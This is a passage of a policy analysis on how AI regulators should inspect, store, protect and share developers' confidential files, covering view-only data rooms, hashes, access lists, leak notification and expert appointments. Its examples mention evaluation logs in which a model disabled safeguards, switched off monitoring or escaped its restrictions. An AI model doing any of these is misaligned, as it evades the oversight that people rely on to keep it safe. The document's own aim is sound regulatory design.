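The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has long experience with both approaches. The NRC's *Regulatory Audits* (2019), an instruction for its reactor staff, covers reviews in which officials read detailed calculations and procedures that a company keeps but hasn't formally submitted. Officials can read these documents at the plant or through an online portal that the company sets up at the NRC's request. The request lists the staff who may log in, and the company has to prevent them from downloading, copying or storing anything. The NRC wants this restriction too, because a file it collects can become an official record that it has to keep.

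NRC staff may use a view-only audit to understand an application, check a detail or work out what to ask for, but they may not base a licensing decision on an audit alone. Anything they rely on for a regulatory finding must go on the docket, the official file of the case. The audit summary must list the documents they examined in enough detail for someone to retrieve them from the company, for instance by title, date and revision number.

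The instruction forbids staff to "borrow" data files or computer code temporarily. Staff who need time to work with a file must do so at the audit site or ask the company to submit the file formally.

Inspections follow different rules, because an inspector may be gathering evidence of a violation. The NRC's *Inspection Documents and Records* (2026), a chapter of its inspection manual, gives inspectors the same access as regular plant employees, who can typically copy, print and download documents with few restrictions. The NRC has possession of any copy an inspector makes, including a passage written out by hand, but not of a document the inspector only views on the company's network.

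One of the manual's examples shows why inspectors sometimes need the copy. An inspector sees from a draft drawing that an electrical modification breaks the rules on separating equipment, and confirms it by looking at the installation. The inspector should keep the draft, because it supports a finding and the inspector might not be able to get it from the company later. In other examples, where a draft only helps an inspector understand the work, the inspector doesn't have to keep it.

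AI regulators could adopt this distinction, but view-only access may not serve them as well as it serves the NRC. A company that wants a nuclear licence has to submit whatever the decision rests on, so it hurts its own application if it doesn't cooperate. European developers don't need the AI Office's permission to release a model, and the Office has to prove a violation before it can fine them, so a developer may benefit if a document disappears.

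### Meta's virtual data room

The Meta case is the best-known European example of a view-only room, though it gives developers less support than they might hope. The Commission first asked Meta for documents by category in March 2019 and received only a handful. It then asked for files containing certain search terms. According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU General Court Rules on Protection of Private Data in Competition Investigations* (2023), the terms included ordinary phrases such as "for free", "big question" and "looked at", which people also use in private messages.

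By May 2020 the Commission had cut the number of employees whose files Meta had to search from 58 to 3, and had suggested a virtual data room for sensitive personal documents unrelated to Meta's business. Meta still went to court, but it handed over almost a million documents that August while its request for interim protection was pending.

On 29 October 2020 the President of the General Court suspended the demand until a special procedure was in place for those personal documents. The Commission could add such a document to the investigation file only after examining it in the data room, as CDE Almería, a European documentation centre, explains. The President found only that the matter was urgent and that the court might later find the original demand unlawful without such safeguards. In its final judgment the court found that Meta had not shown that the data room was inadequate, according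 to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20* (2023).

The data room protected sensitive personal data, such as an employee's private correspondence, not trade secrets. Meta argued that the procedure should also cover business documents containing sensitive personal data, but the court rejected this because it considered the officials' duty of professional secrecy sufficient protection. A developer that wants to keep its training recipe in a data room therefore can't rely on this case alone. It can argue that the method, in which officials look first and add to the file only what they need, also suits trade secrets.

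### Testing the case for inspection in place

The argument for leaving material with the developer has three premises: that a regulator can't leak a copy it doesn't hold, that officials can reach a sound judgement by viewing the material, and that the developer will preserve the original. If all three are true, taking a copy adds risk and has no benefit.

**A regulator that inspects a file in place has no copy of it to leak.** This matters more as more authorities ask for the same material, because each extra copy gives a thief another place to try. As an example with invented figures, if five regulators each held a copy and each had a 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach that year would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%.

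The premise has limits, though. An official who reads about a working attack can remember it, and can record a short secret, such as the settings of a training run, in notes or a photograph of the screen. A data room must also be accessible from outside, so someone who steals an official's password can get in. Inspection in place best protects material too large to memorise, such as model weights or a log with a million entries.

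Viewing is usually enough to judge a safety policy or a 60-page evaluation report, but not a large set of records. If an official spent one minute on each of the million documents that Meta handed over, reading them would take more than eight years of full-time work. Officials also need to do more with evaluation logs than read them, such as counting how often a model disabled a safeguard, rerunning the scoring program, or searching for tests that the developer left out of its report.

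A secure computing environment solves much of this problem, because officials can run their own programs on the data. They might run a script that finds every command that switched off monitoring in the whole log, then leave with a table of counts and a few extracts. Someone still has to check what leaves the system, since a careless or dishonest official could copy out the log a piece at a time. If the developer does the checking, it learns what officials are interested in and could hold back inconvenient results. A separate team at the regulator or an independent host would be better. The secure test environments that the Commission is building would avoid relying on the developer for these checks, but would put the material back in the Commission's custody.

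**The developer will preserve the original.** This is the weakest premise. Logs can be lost innocently when engineers delete old ones to save storage, change file formats or shut down the system that could read them. A developer may go bankrupt or sell the model to another company. Loss may also be deliberate, since a developer has the strongest reason to destroy the logs that matter most to an investigation.

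Nuclear companies have detailed legal duties to keep records, and licence renewal applicants must keep them in a form that officials can audit and retrieve. Illinois requires AI developers to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is in use and five years after that, but not every log the auditor read. In Europe, the Commission has five years after a violation ends to impose a fine. Its investigative steps restart that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. A developer that deletes its logs after 12 months could destroy the evidence long before the Commission's time to impose a fine runs out.

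### What regulators give up without a copy

A regulator that only views a document may struggle to prove what was in it. Suppose an official's notes record 14 test runs in which a model escaped its restrictions, and the developer later says there were 4. Without a copy of the log, a judge has to choose between the official's notes and the developer's account. The Commission also has to provide all the documents mentioned in its preliminary findings, redacted where necessary, before it fines a developer, and it can't provide a document it has only viewed.

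Inspecting in place also makes it harder for officials to tell whether a developer's safeguards are getting better or worse. They need to compare this year's logs with those of earlier models, ideally using the same method. If the earlier logs stayed with the developer, officials must request them again for each comparison, and the developer may no longer have them in a usable form. Staff turnover adds to the problem, especially in a small office where only one or two people may have read a given file.

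Inspecting in place reduces independence because the developer controls the reading room. The developer can open the room for only a few hours a day, organise the files badly or watch which ones officials open. The Commission's rules address some of these problems when it gets access to a model. They prohibit constraints that seriously impede an evaluation and allow the Commission to have the developer's logging switched off. The Illinois Act leaves more to negotiation between developers and auditors. Latham & Watkins advise developers to write security protocols into their auditors' contracts well in advance, so an auditor may have accepted the restrictions before knowing which documents will matter. The law firm also says few auditors are likely to qualify in the early years, which could give good ones enough bargaining power to refuse bad terms.

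These losses are worst for material that supports a finding against the developer. A sensible arrangement would leave weights with the developer and let officials analyse whole logs in a secure environment. The regulator would get a copy of every passage it relies on, with enough of the surrounding record to show that the passage isn't misleading. The rest of the log would stay with the developer, and the regulator would need a way to check later whether anyone had changed it.

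### Keeping a hash instead of the log

A *cryptographic hash* is a short string that a program computes from a file to identify it. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 256 bits from a file of any ordinary size, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a long, unpredictable file from its hash.

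Suppose a developer finishes a test in March and wants to keep the log. The two sides could proceed like this:

1. The developer closes the log, *L*, and computes its hash, *h* = SHA-256(*L*).
2. It sends *h* to the regulator the same day, with the file's name and size. The regulator records when it arrived.
3. Eighteen months later, officials inspect the log. They use their own copy of the program to compute *h*′ from the file the developer shows them.
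4. If *h*′ equals *h*, they are looking at the March file. If it doesn't, the file has changed.

If someone changed "safeguard disabled: yes" to "safeguard disabled: no" in one entry out of a million, the hashes would not match. A mismatch doesn't show which entry changed, or why. Saving the file in a newer format would also cause a mismatch, so the developer has to keep the exact original even if its engineers prefer to work with a converted version.

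A match also can't show whether the log was altered before March, because a developer that edited the log before computing the hash would still pass the check. Shortening the gap between the test and the hash makes this harder. The Commission's rules already allow live data feeds, and a developer could use one to send a hash every few minutes during a test. That would make it difficult to rewrite the record once the result was known, though a developer that controlled the recording software could still falsify entries as they were written.

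Short records need more protection than a hash provides, because anyone who gets the hash can recover the record by hashing every possible value and seeing which one matches. A file that contains only the word "passed" or "failed" has two possible values. A score from 0.0 to 100.0 with one decimal place has 1,001, which a laptop can try in a fraction of a second.

The remedy is a *salt*, a long random number that the developer puts in front of the record before hashing the two together: *h* = SHA-256(*salt* + *record*), where + means joining end to end. With a random salt of 256 bits, someone testing the guess "failed" would also have to guess which of 2²⁵⁶ salts the developer used, which is infeasible. The developer stores the salt with the record and shows both to officials when they inspect it. The regulator shouldn't keep the salt beside the hash, because a thief who took both could test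 guesses again. Each record needs a new salt, so that revealing one salt doesn't expose the other records to guessing, and all salts should have the same length, so that nobody can dispute where the salt ends and the record begins.

If the regulator stores a single hash of a whole log, officials need the entire file to check even one line. The developer can avoid this by building a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each entry with its own salt, because a single entry, unlike a whole log, may be short enough to guess. It then combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. A million entries take 20 rounds, and the regulator still stores only the final 64 characters. To prove that an entry is genuine, the developer shows officials the entry, its salt and 20 other hashes, which let them recompute the final hash. Officials could check 200 random entries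 this way without seeing the rest.

Registering a hash of the log doesn't stop a developer from losing the log or refusing to show it. The regulator would have only the hash, 64 characters from which nobody could rebuild the file. It could show that the developer had once registered a log, so the company couldn't plausibly claim that none had existed, but it couldn't show what was in it. A dishonest developer might choose to lose the log if the penalty for that were lower than the penalty for what the log contained. The hash therefore has to come with a legal duty to preserve the file and a penalty that makes losing it the worse option, for example a rule that lets the regulator assume the missing evidence was unfavourable.

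Regulators could guard against loss more directly by holding an encrypted copy while an independent third party keeps the key. A thief who broke into the regulator's systems would get an unreadable file, and the developer couldn't destroy the evidence by deleting its own copy. But the regulator would have custody again, and the copy's security would depend on the third party protecting the key.

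## Storing the material: security, restricted access and copy controls

Once a regulator has its own copy of a developer's file, it has to protect that copy from outside attackers, from careless employees who lose a laptop or e-mail the wrong attachment, and from disloyal employees who can open the file legitimately and then sell it, leak it or take it to a new job. No single safeguard protects against all three. Encryption, for example, can prevent a thief who steals a hard disk from reading the file, but not an official who knows the password.

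Suppose a developer sends the European Commission a 60-page report on a hacking test, with the full log attached. The report contains scores for an unreleased model, and the log contains a working attack on software that other companies still use. The Commission must keep both secret while its staff use them every day.

### What the statutes require

The AI Act requires authorities to adopt "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures. California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to staff with a specific need to know and to protect the material from unauthorized access. Illinois places the same duty on its emergency management agency and Attorney General. In both states, the duty covers only reports about a developer's internal use of its own models, not reports of critical safety incidents, which may also describe how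 a safeguard failed.

None of these provisions sets a technical standard. An agency could comply by keeping the material on an isolated computer in a locked room, but it might also argue that a password-protected folder on the office network is enough. The European Commission's procedural rules require the Commission to assess an outside expert's security protocols before appointing that expert, but they set no standard for the Commission's own storage.

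The EPA set far more detailed rules for chemical data that companies mark as confidential. Its *TSCA CBI Protection Manual* (2003) covers details such as the locks on filing cabinets and the colour of the cover sheet, which must be green. Parts of it are now outdated, such as the rules on fax machines, modems and typewriter ribbons. If Congress had put those rules in a statute, it would have had to amend the statute to remove them.

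Detailed rules are also a burden for agencies that already have their own. When the EPA drafted guidance on giving states access to confidential chemical data, ECOS (2018), which represents state environmental agencies, argued that a state with adequate procedures shouldn't have to recreate the EPA's, and that the EPA should review what each state already does. That is reasonable for a state with a working system, but an office that has never held a developer's evaluation logs has no procedures for them to review, and a developer can't assess procedures that nobody has written down.

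The best arrangement is probably for the statute to set a broad duty and for the agency to publish and update a detailed manual. The EPA describes its manual as a "living" document, and a manager who needs an exception must apply in writing. Publishing the manual lets developers know what will happen to their files before they send them, and lets judges check the agency's conduct against it. An attacker would learn little from the manual as long as the agency left out passwords and network layouts.

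### Registering and labelling the file

Under Article 14 of the Commission's rules, the developer must sign the file with a Qualified Electronic Signature, a type of digital signature that EU law regulates closely. The signature lets the Commission check who signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since, which helps it detect forged reports and tampering in transit. If the Commission can't verify the signature, it treats the document as not received.

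The developer should also encrypt the file, because a signature doesn't hide its contents. Article 14 doesn't expressly require encryption, though the Commission may issue technical specifications for sending and signing documents. A developer that chooses its own encryption method should agree it with the Commission first. The Commission treats an "inoperable or unusable" document as not received, which presumably includes a file it can't decrypt.

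A document counts as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement. By then it may have been on the Commission's servers for days, so the Commission needs to protect it from the moment it arrives.

At the EPA, designated document control officers receive confidential files. Any other employee who gets one by mistake should take it to an officer immediately, and within three business days at the latest. The officer gives the document a number and records when it arrived, who sent it, how many pages it has and roughly what it is about. If staff aren't sure whether a document is confidential, they treat it as confidential until they have checked with its author.

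This system mainly guards against carelessness, because staff can't easily notice a missing file if nobody recorded its arrival. It can't recover copies made before registration. For example, a developer that e-mails its report to the wrong official leaves copies in two mailboxes and possibly on several servers. The EPA forbids its staff to e-mail confidential chemical data except on networks approved for such data.

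A single "confidential" label is not enough for the hacking report, because its scores and the attack in the log stay sensitive for different lengths of time. If the Commission stores the two parts separately, a lawyer checking whether the developer met a deadline never has to open the attack. Labels only help if officials apply them correctly, and a disloyal employee could use them to find the most valuable files.

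Officials also create confidential material when they write about a developer's documents. An investigator might condense a report into one page with the best scores, the key settings and the weakest safeguard, and a rival would probably rather have that page than the original. The EPA calls such drafts and notes "working papers". Each one needs a green cover sheet, but authors don't have to register them while they keep them under their own control. A working paper goes into the tracking system when it is finished or when someone sends it to another facility.

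That exemption saves a lot of paperwork, but it leaves some of the most useful documents out of the records. An AI regulator could fix this by having staff write their notes in the secure system, which would register each note automatically.

### Computers without an internet connection

The EPA's manual allows staff to process confidential chemical data only on computers that are permanently disconnected from all networks or connected only to a separate, approved network. This leaves an attacker on the internet with no direct route to the files. EPA staff training repeats the rule and adds that the computers must normally be in approved secure areas.

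The same rule prevents a mistake that was hard to foresee when the manual was written in 2003. An official who pastes a long log into a commercial chatbot for a summary sends it to the company that runs the chatbot, which may compete directly with the developer that supplied the log. The official can't reach the chatbot from an offline computer. Isolating the computer also contains any attack code in the log if somebody runs it by accident.

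Isolated computers are inconvenient. Technicians have to install updates by hand, and one machine may not have enough computing power to process large logs. Staff who find the computers too slow may look for ways around them. Isolation also doesn't protect the material from a disloyal employee who has access to the room.

American courts have dealt with this problem in software disputes, where one company's experts may have to read another's source code. The US District Court for the District of Delaware's *Default Standard for Access to Source Code* applies when the two sides can't agree on their own rules. The owner puts a single copy of the code on a password-protected, stand-alone computer and gives it to an independent escrow agent for safekeeping. From then until the end of discovery, when the sides exchange evidence, nobody from the owner's side may use the computer. The other side's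 approved readers can therefore work without the owner watching them or changing the files.

The computer must have software for searching the code, comparing files and finding patterns across many of them. A regulator could provide the same tools for reading logs. The owner also supplies a list of every file with its MD5 hash. A regulator should use SHA-256 instead, because people can now construct two different files with the same MD5 hash.

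Besides using isolated rooms, the EPA now gives employees access through a virtual desktop infrastructure, according to training pages updated in October 2024. This system displays files on an employee's screen while the data stays on a central server. The EPA reserves the right to withdraw this access to protect the data. The index to its *TSCA CBI Training* lists a section on using the system "only in private controllable spaces", which suggests that some people use it outside the secure areas.

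The trend makes sense, since companies increasingly submit their data electronically. The EPA's *Confidential Business Information Claims Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2023), a rule on how companies claim confidentiality, expanded the requirements for electronic reporting. A virtual desktop protects the file if an employee loses a laptop, because the file isn't stored there. But as with a data room, someone can still photograph the screen or use a stolen password. The Commission could use a virtual desktop for the report and keep the log on an isolated machine.

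Whichever system it chooses, the Commission should encrypt the stored files and keep the keys elsewhere, so that someone who steals a disk or backup tape can't read the files on it. Encryption no longer protects a file once an authorized reader opens it. Anyone who can see the text on the screen can then read it, including an attacker who has taken over that reader's account.

### Choosing and checking the readers

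Need-to-know access requires a list of names. To get on the EPA's list, an employee must need the data for a particular job, read the manual, watch a security briefing and get a supervisor's signature. Document control officers then check the request, and one adds the name. Volunteers and most student interns aren't eligible.

Access lasts a year. Employees who renew up to 29 days late have their access suspended, and those who are 30 or more days late lose it and must repeat the initial process. At each renewal, employees check a list of the documents signed out to them and confirm that they still have each one. If they leave or no longer need the data, the EPA removes them from the access list, cancels their passwords and entry cards, and changes the combinations of the locks they could open.

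A short access list matters because any reader could leak the material. Suppose, for illustration, that each reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a file in a given year, independently of the others. If all 40 safety staff at the AI Office can open the hacking report, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 3.9% a year. With five readers, it falls to about 0.5%. The Delaware standard is even stricter and allows the requesting side only two outside lawyers and two experts.

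An access list can be too short. If only two people may read the log and one of them misunderstands it, nobody else can catch the mistake. Need-to-know rules should therefore allow a second technical reader, especially before the Commission makes a finding against a developer.

The Commission also needs a record of who opened which file and when. This is the main protection against disloyal employees, because access checks don't stop them. If someone who works on copyright downloads hundreds of hacking logs late at night, the security team should be alerted. The record can't undo the download, and it only helps if someone reads it. A system administrator might also be able to delete the record, so a separate team should keep a second copy where the administrator can't change it.

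Readers can't return what they remember, and no computer can control it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*, a model that the two sides in a case can adapt, includes an optional rule that restricts how readers use this knowledge. Anyone who sees the most sensitive material may not help write patent applications on the same subject until two years after the case ends.

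An AI regulator could adapt this for staff who see training methods, for example by barring them from similar work at a rival developer for a fixed period. A two-year bar would cover much of the useful life of a training method. But it would make hiring harder for a small office that competes with AI companies for engineers, so the bar should apply only to the few people who read the most valuable files.

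### Printing, exporting and watermarking

Someone will eventually need part of the hacking report outside the secure system, perhaps to attach a page to a letter. Under the Northern California order, lawyers read source code on a computer without network access and may not copy any of it onto a storage device. They can ask for paper copies of limited portions that are reasonably necessary for court papers, expert reports or hearings, but not just to read the code on paper. They must keep the pages in a locked area, may not scan them, and must record everyone who inspects the code.

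The owner may watch the people reading its code, but only to make sure they don't record, copy or transmit it. A regulator that wants similar supervision should have its own security team do it, not the developer.

Courts have adjusted these rules from case to case. In *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc* (2013), the court made the reviewers read Apple's code, and write their notes, on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied. It banned mobile phones from the review, and Apple promised to provide a landline. The court also refused to let the reviewers make electronic copies, and they had to justify any request for paper copies that Apple challenged. A regulator could reasonably adopt the phone ban. It should supply the note-taking computer itself, since even encrypted notes are safer on a machine that doesn't belong to the company under investigation.

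In *Farstone Tech., Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* (2014), Apple proposed that the court presume any printout over 30 pages excessive and cap the total at 250 pages or 10% of the code, whichever was greater. The court rejected those numbers as arbitrary and kept the test of what was reasonably necessary.

Fixed page limits work badly, as applying Apple's cap to an AI log shows. At 50 lines a page, a log with a million one-line entries fills 20,000 pages. A ten per cent cap would let an official print 2,000 of those pages, or 100,000 entries. The most valuable secret in the file might be a table of settings that fits on one page. Requiring officials to explain why they need each page will usually protect the file better, although someone has to review the explanations.

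At the EPA, normally only document control officers may photocopy registered documents. Each copy gets its own number and cover sheet. An employee who hands out working papers at a meeting must number the copies "1 of 6", "2 of 6" and so on. The employee must collect the copies at the end and destroy them, and the numbering makes a missing copy obvious before everyone leaves.

A system for viewing digital files can watermark every page with the reader's name and the time, so that a photograph of the page can be traced to the person who opened it. This makes honest staff more careful and may deter disloyal ones. It won't stop someone who retypes the important numbers or crops the name out of the photograph. If an attacker used a stolen account, the watermark could also lead investigators to suspect the wrong person.

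The Commission should keep an untouched original as evidence and give readers watermarked copies, because adding a watermark changes a file's hash. Some systems hide a slightly different pattern in each copy to identify a leaker. In a safety report, the pattern should affect only spacing or layout, because a changed score or word could mislead an investigator.

### Telling the developer about a leak

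If the log leaks, the developer needs to know quickly so that it can change exposed passwords, repair its safeguards or warn customers. The companies whose software the attack targets need a warning too. The Commission's procedural rules do not require anyone to notify either of them.

The EPA's manual has a full procedure for losses and leaks:

1. An employee who suspects a breach tells a supervisor within one working day and files a written report within two business days.
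2. The division director has two business days after receiving the report to pass it to the security staff, unless the director concludes that nothing went wrong.
3. The security staff investigate if they think it necessary. If they find that a loss or improper disclosure is likely, they telephone the company within two working days, once a senior official has approved the call.
4. After the final investigation report, the EPA has four business days to write to the company, naming the document and the date of the loss or disclosure.

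These steps make it difficult for an office to hide a mistake. However, four business days can pass before the security staff receive the case, and the manual sets no deadline for the investigation. That delay may be tolerable for a chemical formula, but a working attack can cause harm the day it is disclosed.

The Northern California order requires faster action. A party that learns it has disclosed protected material to the wrong person must immediately notify the owner in writing and try its best to get the copies back. It must also explain the order to the recipient and ask them to sign an agreement to follow it. This procedure works when a lawyer sends a file to the wrong address, but not when an anonymous hacker steals one, because the hacker won't sign the agreement.

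Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state once they have good reason to believe one has occurred. It would be fair to give regulators the same deadline to notify a developer once they have good reason to believe they have lost its file, and a shorter one if the material could help an attacker. Some early warnings will be false alarms, but a developer can usually recover more easily from an unnecessary password change than from not knowing about a loss for a week.

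### Punishing officials who leak

The EPA's manual allows managers to discipline people for breaking its rules even when no confidential data leaks. Managers can require more training or suspend someone's access to the data, and should consider a penalty for gross negligence or a repeat violation. Cases with substantial evidence of a knowing or willful disclosure go to the EPA's Inspector General, who investigates misconduct inside the agency.

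In 2003, a federal employee who deliberately disclosed confidential chemical data faced a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress amended the chemical law's confidentiality provisions in 2016, so those figures may be out of date. A broader federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1905, covers federal employees who disclose trade secrets in other fields, but not the state officials who receive developers' reports in California and Illinois.

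Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union binds Commission officials to professional secrecy, even after they leave. The Commission's rules extend that duty to the outside experts it appoints to evaluate models. Article 339 sets no penalty, so any punishment has to come from staff rules or other laws.

Penalties like these can't deter a foreign hacker, and they are rarely appropriate for an honest mistake. A $5,000 fine would do little to deter someone selling a training recipe worth millions, although the threat of prison and the end of a career might. Investigators have to identify the leaker before anyone can be punished, so access records and watermarks are as important as the size of the penalty.

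### What reduces the expected loss most

A simple calculation helps to decide which safeguards deserve the most effort. Let *n* be the number of authorities holding a file, *p* the chance that any one of them leaks it in a given year, *t* the number of years they keep it, and *V* the damage if it gets out. If leaks are independent and only the first one does damage, the expected loss is:

*V* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)]

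The expression in square brackets is the chance of at least one leak. As an invented example, suppose four authorities each hold the hacking report for ten years, each has a 2% chance of leaking it in any year, and a leak would cost €50 million. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%, and the expected loss is about €27.7 million.

| Change to the starting case | Chance of a leak | Expected loss |
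|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | €27.7 million |
| Better security halves the yearly risk to 1% | 33% | €16.6 million |
| One authority holds the file instead of four | 18% | €9.1 million |
| The authorities keep it for two years instead of ten | 15% | €7.5 million |
| They keep only extracts, worth €5 million to a thief | 55% | €2.8 million |
| All four changes together | 2% | €0.1 million |

Keeping less valuable material helps most in this example, largely because the extracts are worth only a tenth as much as the full file. But halving the value would still help more than halving any other factor. It would cut the expected loss to €13.9 million, compared with about €16.6 million for halving the yearly risk, the number of holders or the number of years. When a leak is already likely, removing some of the ways it could happen still leaves many others, whereas a less valuable file does less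 damage whoever leaks it.

Several of the assumptions are doubtful. Commercial secrets lose value over time, so deleting a file after two years would probably save a developer less than the figure in the table. The authorities' risks may not be independent. If all four use the same file-transfer software, one flaw could expose every copy at once. In the extreme case where they always leak together, cutting the number of holders from four to one would save nothing.

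The table also omits the harm to an investigation from not having the full file. The calculation is therefore a much clearer argument for leaving out material that an investigation doesn't need, such as the settings of an unrelated training run, than for giving up evidence.

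## Sharing with outside experts and other authorities

Sharing a developer's file makes a leak more likely, but a regulator often can't use the file without outside help. Few officials could tell from a million log entries whether a model really broke into a system or just exploited a mistake in the test. Several authorities may also have powers over the same incident. An attack by AI agents could concern an AI regulator, a cybersecurity agency, the police and a foreign government whose companies the agents attacked.

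*Onward sharing* means that a regulator gives developer documentation, or access to it, to a chosen recipient who is expected to keep it confidential. Information shared this way can remain a trade secret if the recipient protects it, but not if it is published. Onward sharing becomes more like publication each time the documentation is passed on, because the regulator may not know who the later recipients are.

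### How the European Commission appoints experts

The European Commission's procedural rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, an online edition of the text from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Article 4 gives the Commission three ways to appoint an expert to evaluate a model. It can publish a call for applications and keep a standing list of experts, then choose from that list without another competition. It can directly appoint a member of the scientific panel, which has up to 60 members. Or it can follow a procedure in the EU's general financial rules.

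Article 3 requires the Commission to check an expert's ties to AI providers, such as shared owners, managers, staff or resources. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the provider under evaluation or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Including other providers makes sense for confidentiality, since an expert who recently worked for a rival could pass secrets to it. The Commission must also consider whether the expert has evaluated models for it before. The rules give no reason for this, and in a small field it could count against the most experienced people.

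The Commission only has to take these ties into account, so a recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, called the draft criteria weaker than those of comparable EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, makes experts declare five years of interests, and its *Trusted science* describes unconditional restrictions on people who work for the food industry.

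Copying those rules now might leave the Commission with hardly anyone to appoint. Uuk acknowledges this and proposes ignoring experts' past ties until 2 August 2028, then excluding anyone with a conflict of interest involving any provider in the previous 12 months. That is sensible for recruitment, but until then it would let someone who had just left one developer read a competitor's training methods. The Commission could reduce the risk by giving such people files on safeguards or test results rather than training methods.

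Uuk also objected that the draft overlooked research funding, access to computing power and seats on advisory boards. The final rules partly fix this by requiring a declaration of interest, whose content follows the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the scientific panel. Experts must declare anything that could reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close family members. Panel members' declarations go on a public website, but the procedural rules don't require the Commission to publish those of other evaluators, so a developer may struggle to spot a conflict.

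### Experts' duties during and after the work

Experts must commit to keeping sensitive information confidential, intact and available to the Commission. For example, an expert who encrypts the only copy of a test result and then loses the password has failed to keep it available.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission assesses whether they have their own security protocols or access to someone else's. A university researcher without a secure laboratory could presumably qualify by working in one that the Commission provides. Experts commit to maintaining these protocols throughout their appointment. Under Article 78(2) of the AI Act, which Article 3 extends to them, they must also protect the data with adequate and effective cybersecurity measures and delete it as soon as they no longer need it. An expert who leaves the data on an old backup drive after finishing the work would normally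 break that rule, but Article 3 doesn't require anyone to check that the data has been deleted.

A developer may send the Commission reasoned observations about the experts who evaluate its model, for instance to object that one of them advises a competitor. However, the rules set no deadline for telling the developer who the experts are, and they don't provide for a pause while the Commission considers the objection. The expert may therefore have read all the documentation before the Commission agrees with the developer.

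The Commission may end an appointment if:

- a material change casts serious doubt on the expert's independence
- the expert fails to maintain adequate confidentiality measures
- the developer's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the AI Act's criteria.

Developers' objections must meet a high standard, probably to stop companies from challenging every competent evaluator. (The provision cites the wrong paragraph for these objections, apparently a drafting error.) The Commission doesn't have to act on any of these grounds, so it could keep an expert who had been careless with a file.

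Neither article bars an expert from joining a rival developer right after an evaluation. Professional secrecy still applies, but it is hard to enforce against know-how. A former evaluator who advises a new employer to drop a particular training method may reveal an expensive discovery without sharing any documents, and nobody outside that company would notice.

Uuk proposed banning experts from working for any provider of general-purpose models for 12 months after an appointment, mainly to stop them from writing favourable reports in the hope of a job. The Commission didn't adopt the ban. Outside advisers who read the case file for an accused company face stricter rules than the Commission's own experts, and must report certain new jobs for three years after the investigation. The Commission could easily impose the same duty on its experts. A ban would protect developers better, but it could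 drive away evaluators who earn most of their income from the industry.

The scientific panel has narrower access when it asks the AI Office to obtain a developer's documents. A third of the panel, or 20 people if it is full, must support the request, but only the rapporteur who leads the task and the contributors, normally two, can read the reply. According to the preamble to the panel's rules, these readers first declare how they will use and protect the information, and the Office can refuse them access if it foresees a security risk.

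### Sharing among European authorities

National authorities also enforce the AI Act, and they can ask the scientific panel for help with their own cases. According to the Council of the European Union's text of the preamble to the Act's 2026 amendments, the Commission and national authorities should avoid overlaps, inconsistent interpretations and divergent enforcement. That would be difficult without exchanging some information.

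Under Recital 167 of the EU AI Act, everyone involved in carrying out the Act should keep information confidential "in accordance with Union or national law". A developer's file should therefore stay confidential when the Commission passes it to a national authority, but the detailed rules and penalties may then be different.

The Commission's procedural rules are stricter about material from a formal case that could end in a fine. They ban the disclosure of secrets from the case file, including to regulators outside the EU. They set no terms for sharing with foreign regulators, so the Commission could share these secrets with them only if the Act itself allowed it.

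A developer under investigation may never learn of a transfer, because its right to see the case file doesn't cover correspondence between the Commission and other authorities, where evidence of the transfer would probably be.

### What American states may pass on

Under California's SB 53, the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may send reports of critical safety incidents to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. They may also send them reports from whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. The Illinois General Assembly adopted a matching list of recipients in SB 315, but only for incident reports.

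Officials in both states must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security when they transmit a report. This duty doesn't clearly rule out any particular transfer, so an official who seriously considers the risks and then sends an unredacted report to 20 offices has probably complied. The sharing provisions don't require officials to record their reasons, inform the developer or obtain a promise of confidentiality from the recipient.

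The risk from incident reports is limited because the law requires little detail in them. They must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Both states' reporting systems must also cover whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Such a report can embarrass a company, but it will rarely contain enough detail for someone to repeat an attack. SB 53 sets no such format for employees' reports, which could include whole logs.

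Officials should have this freedom in emergencies. If someone is using a model to attack hospitals, California shouldn't have to negotiate a confidentiality agreement before it warns the federal government. But most transfers won't be emergencies, so this only justifies an emergency exception.

Both statutes also provide for developers to follow equivalent federal reporting rules instead of the state's, even if the federal rules don't require developers to send reports to the state. This would mean fewer copies of each report, but the state would depend on federal officials to share what they receive. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. A broad nondisclosure clause in such a contract might prevent California from learning of an incident at all.

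### Legislators and Congress

A legislature is a risky recipient because many members and staff may expect to read what arrives, and much of their work is public. But legislators need some access to judge whether officials are using their powers well. Since state officials don't have to transmit reports, they could let a few committee members read a report without giving them a copy. Neither statute addresses what happens if legislators use other powers to demand a copy.

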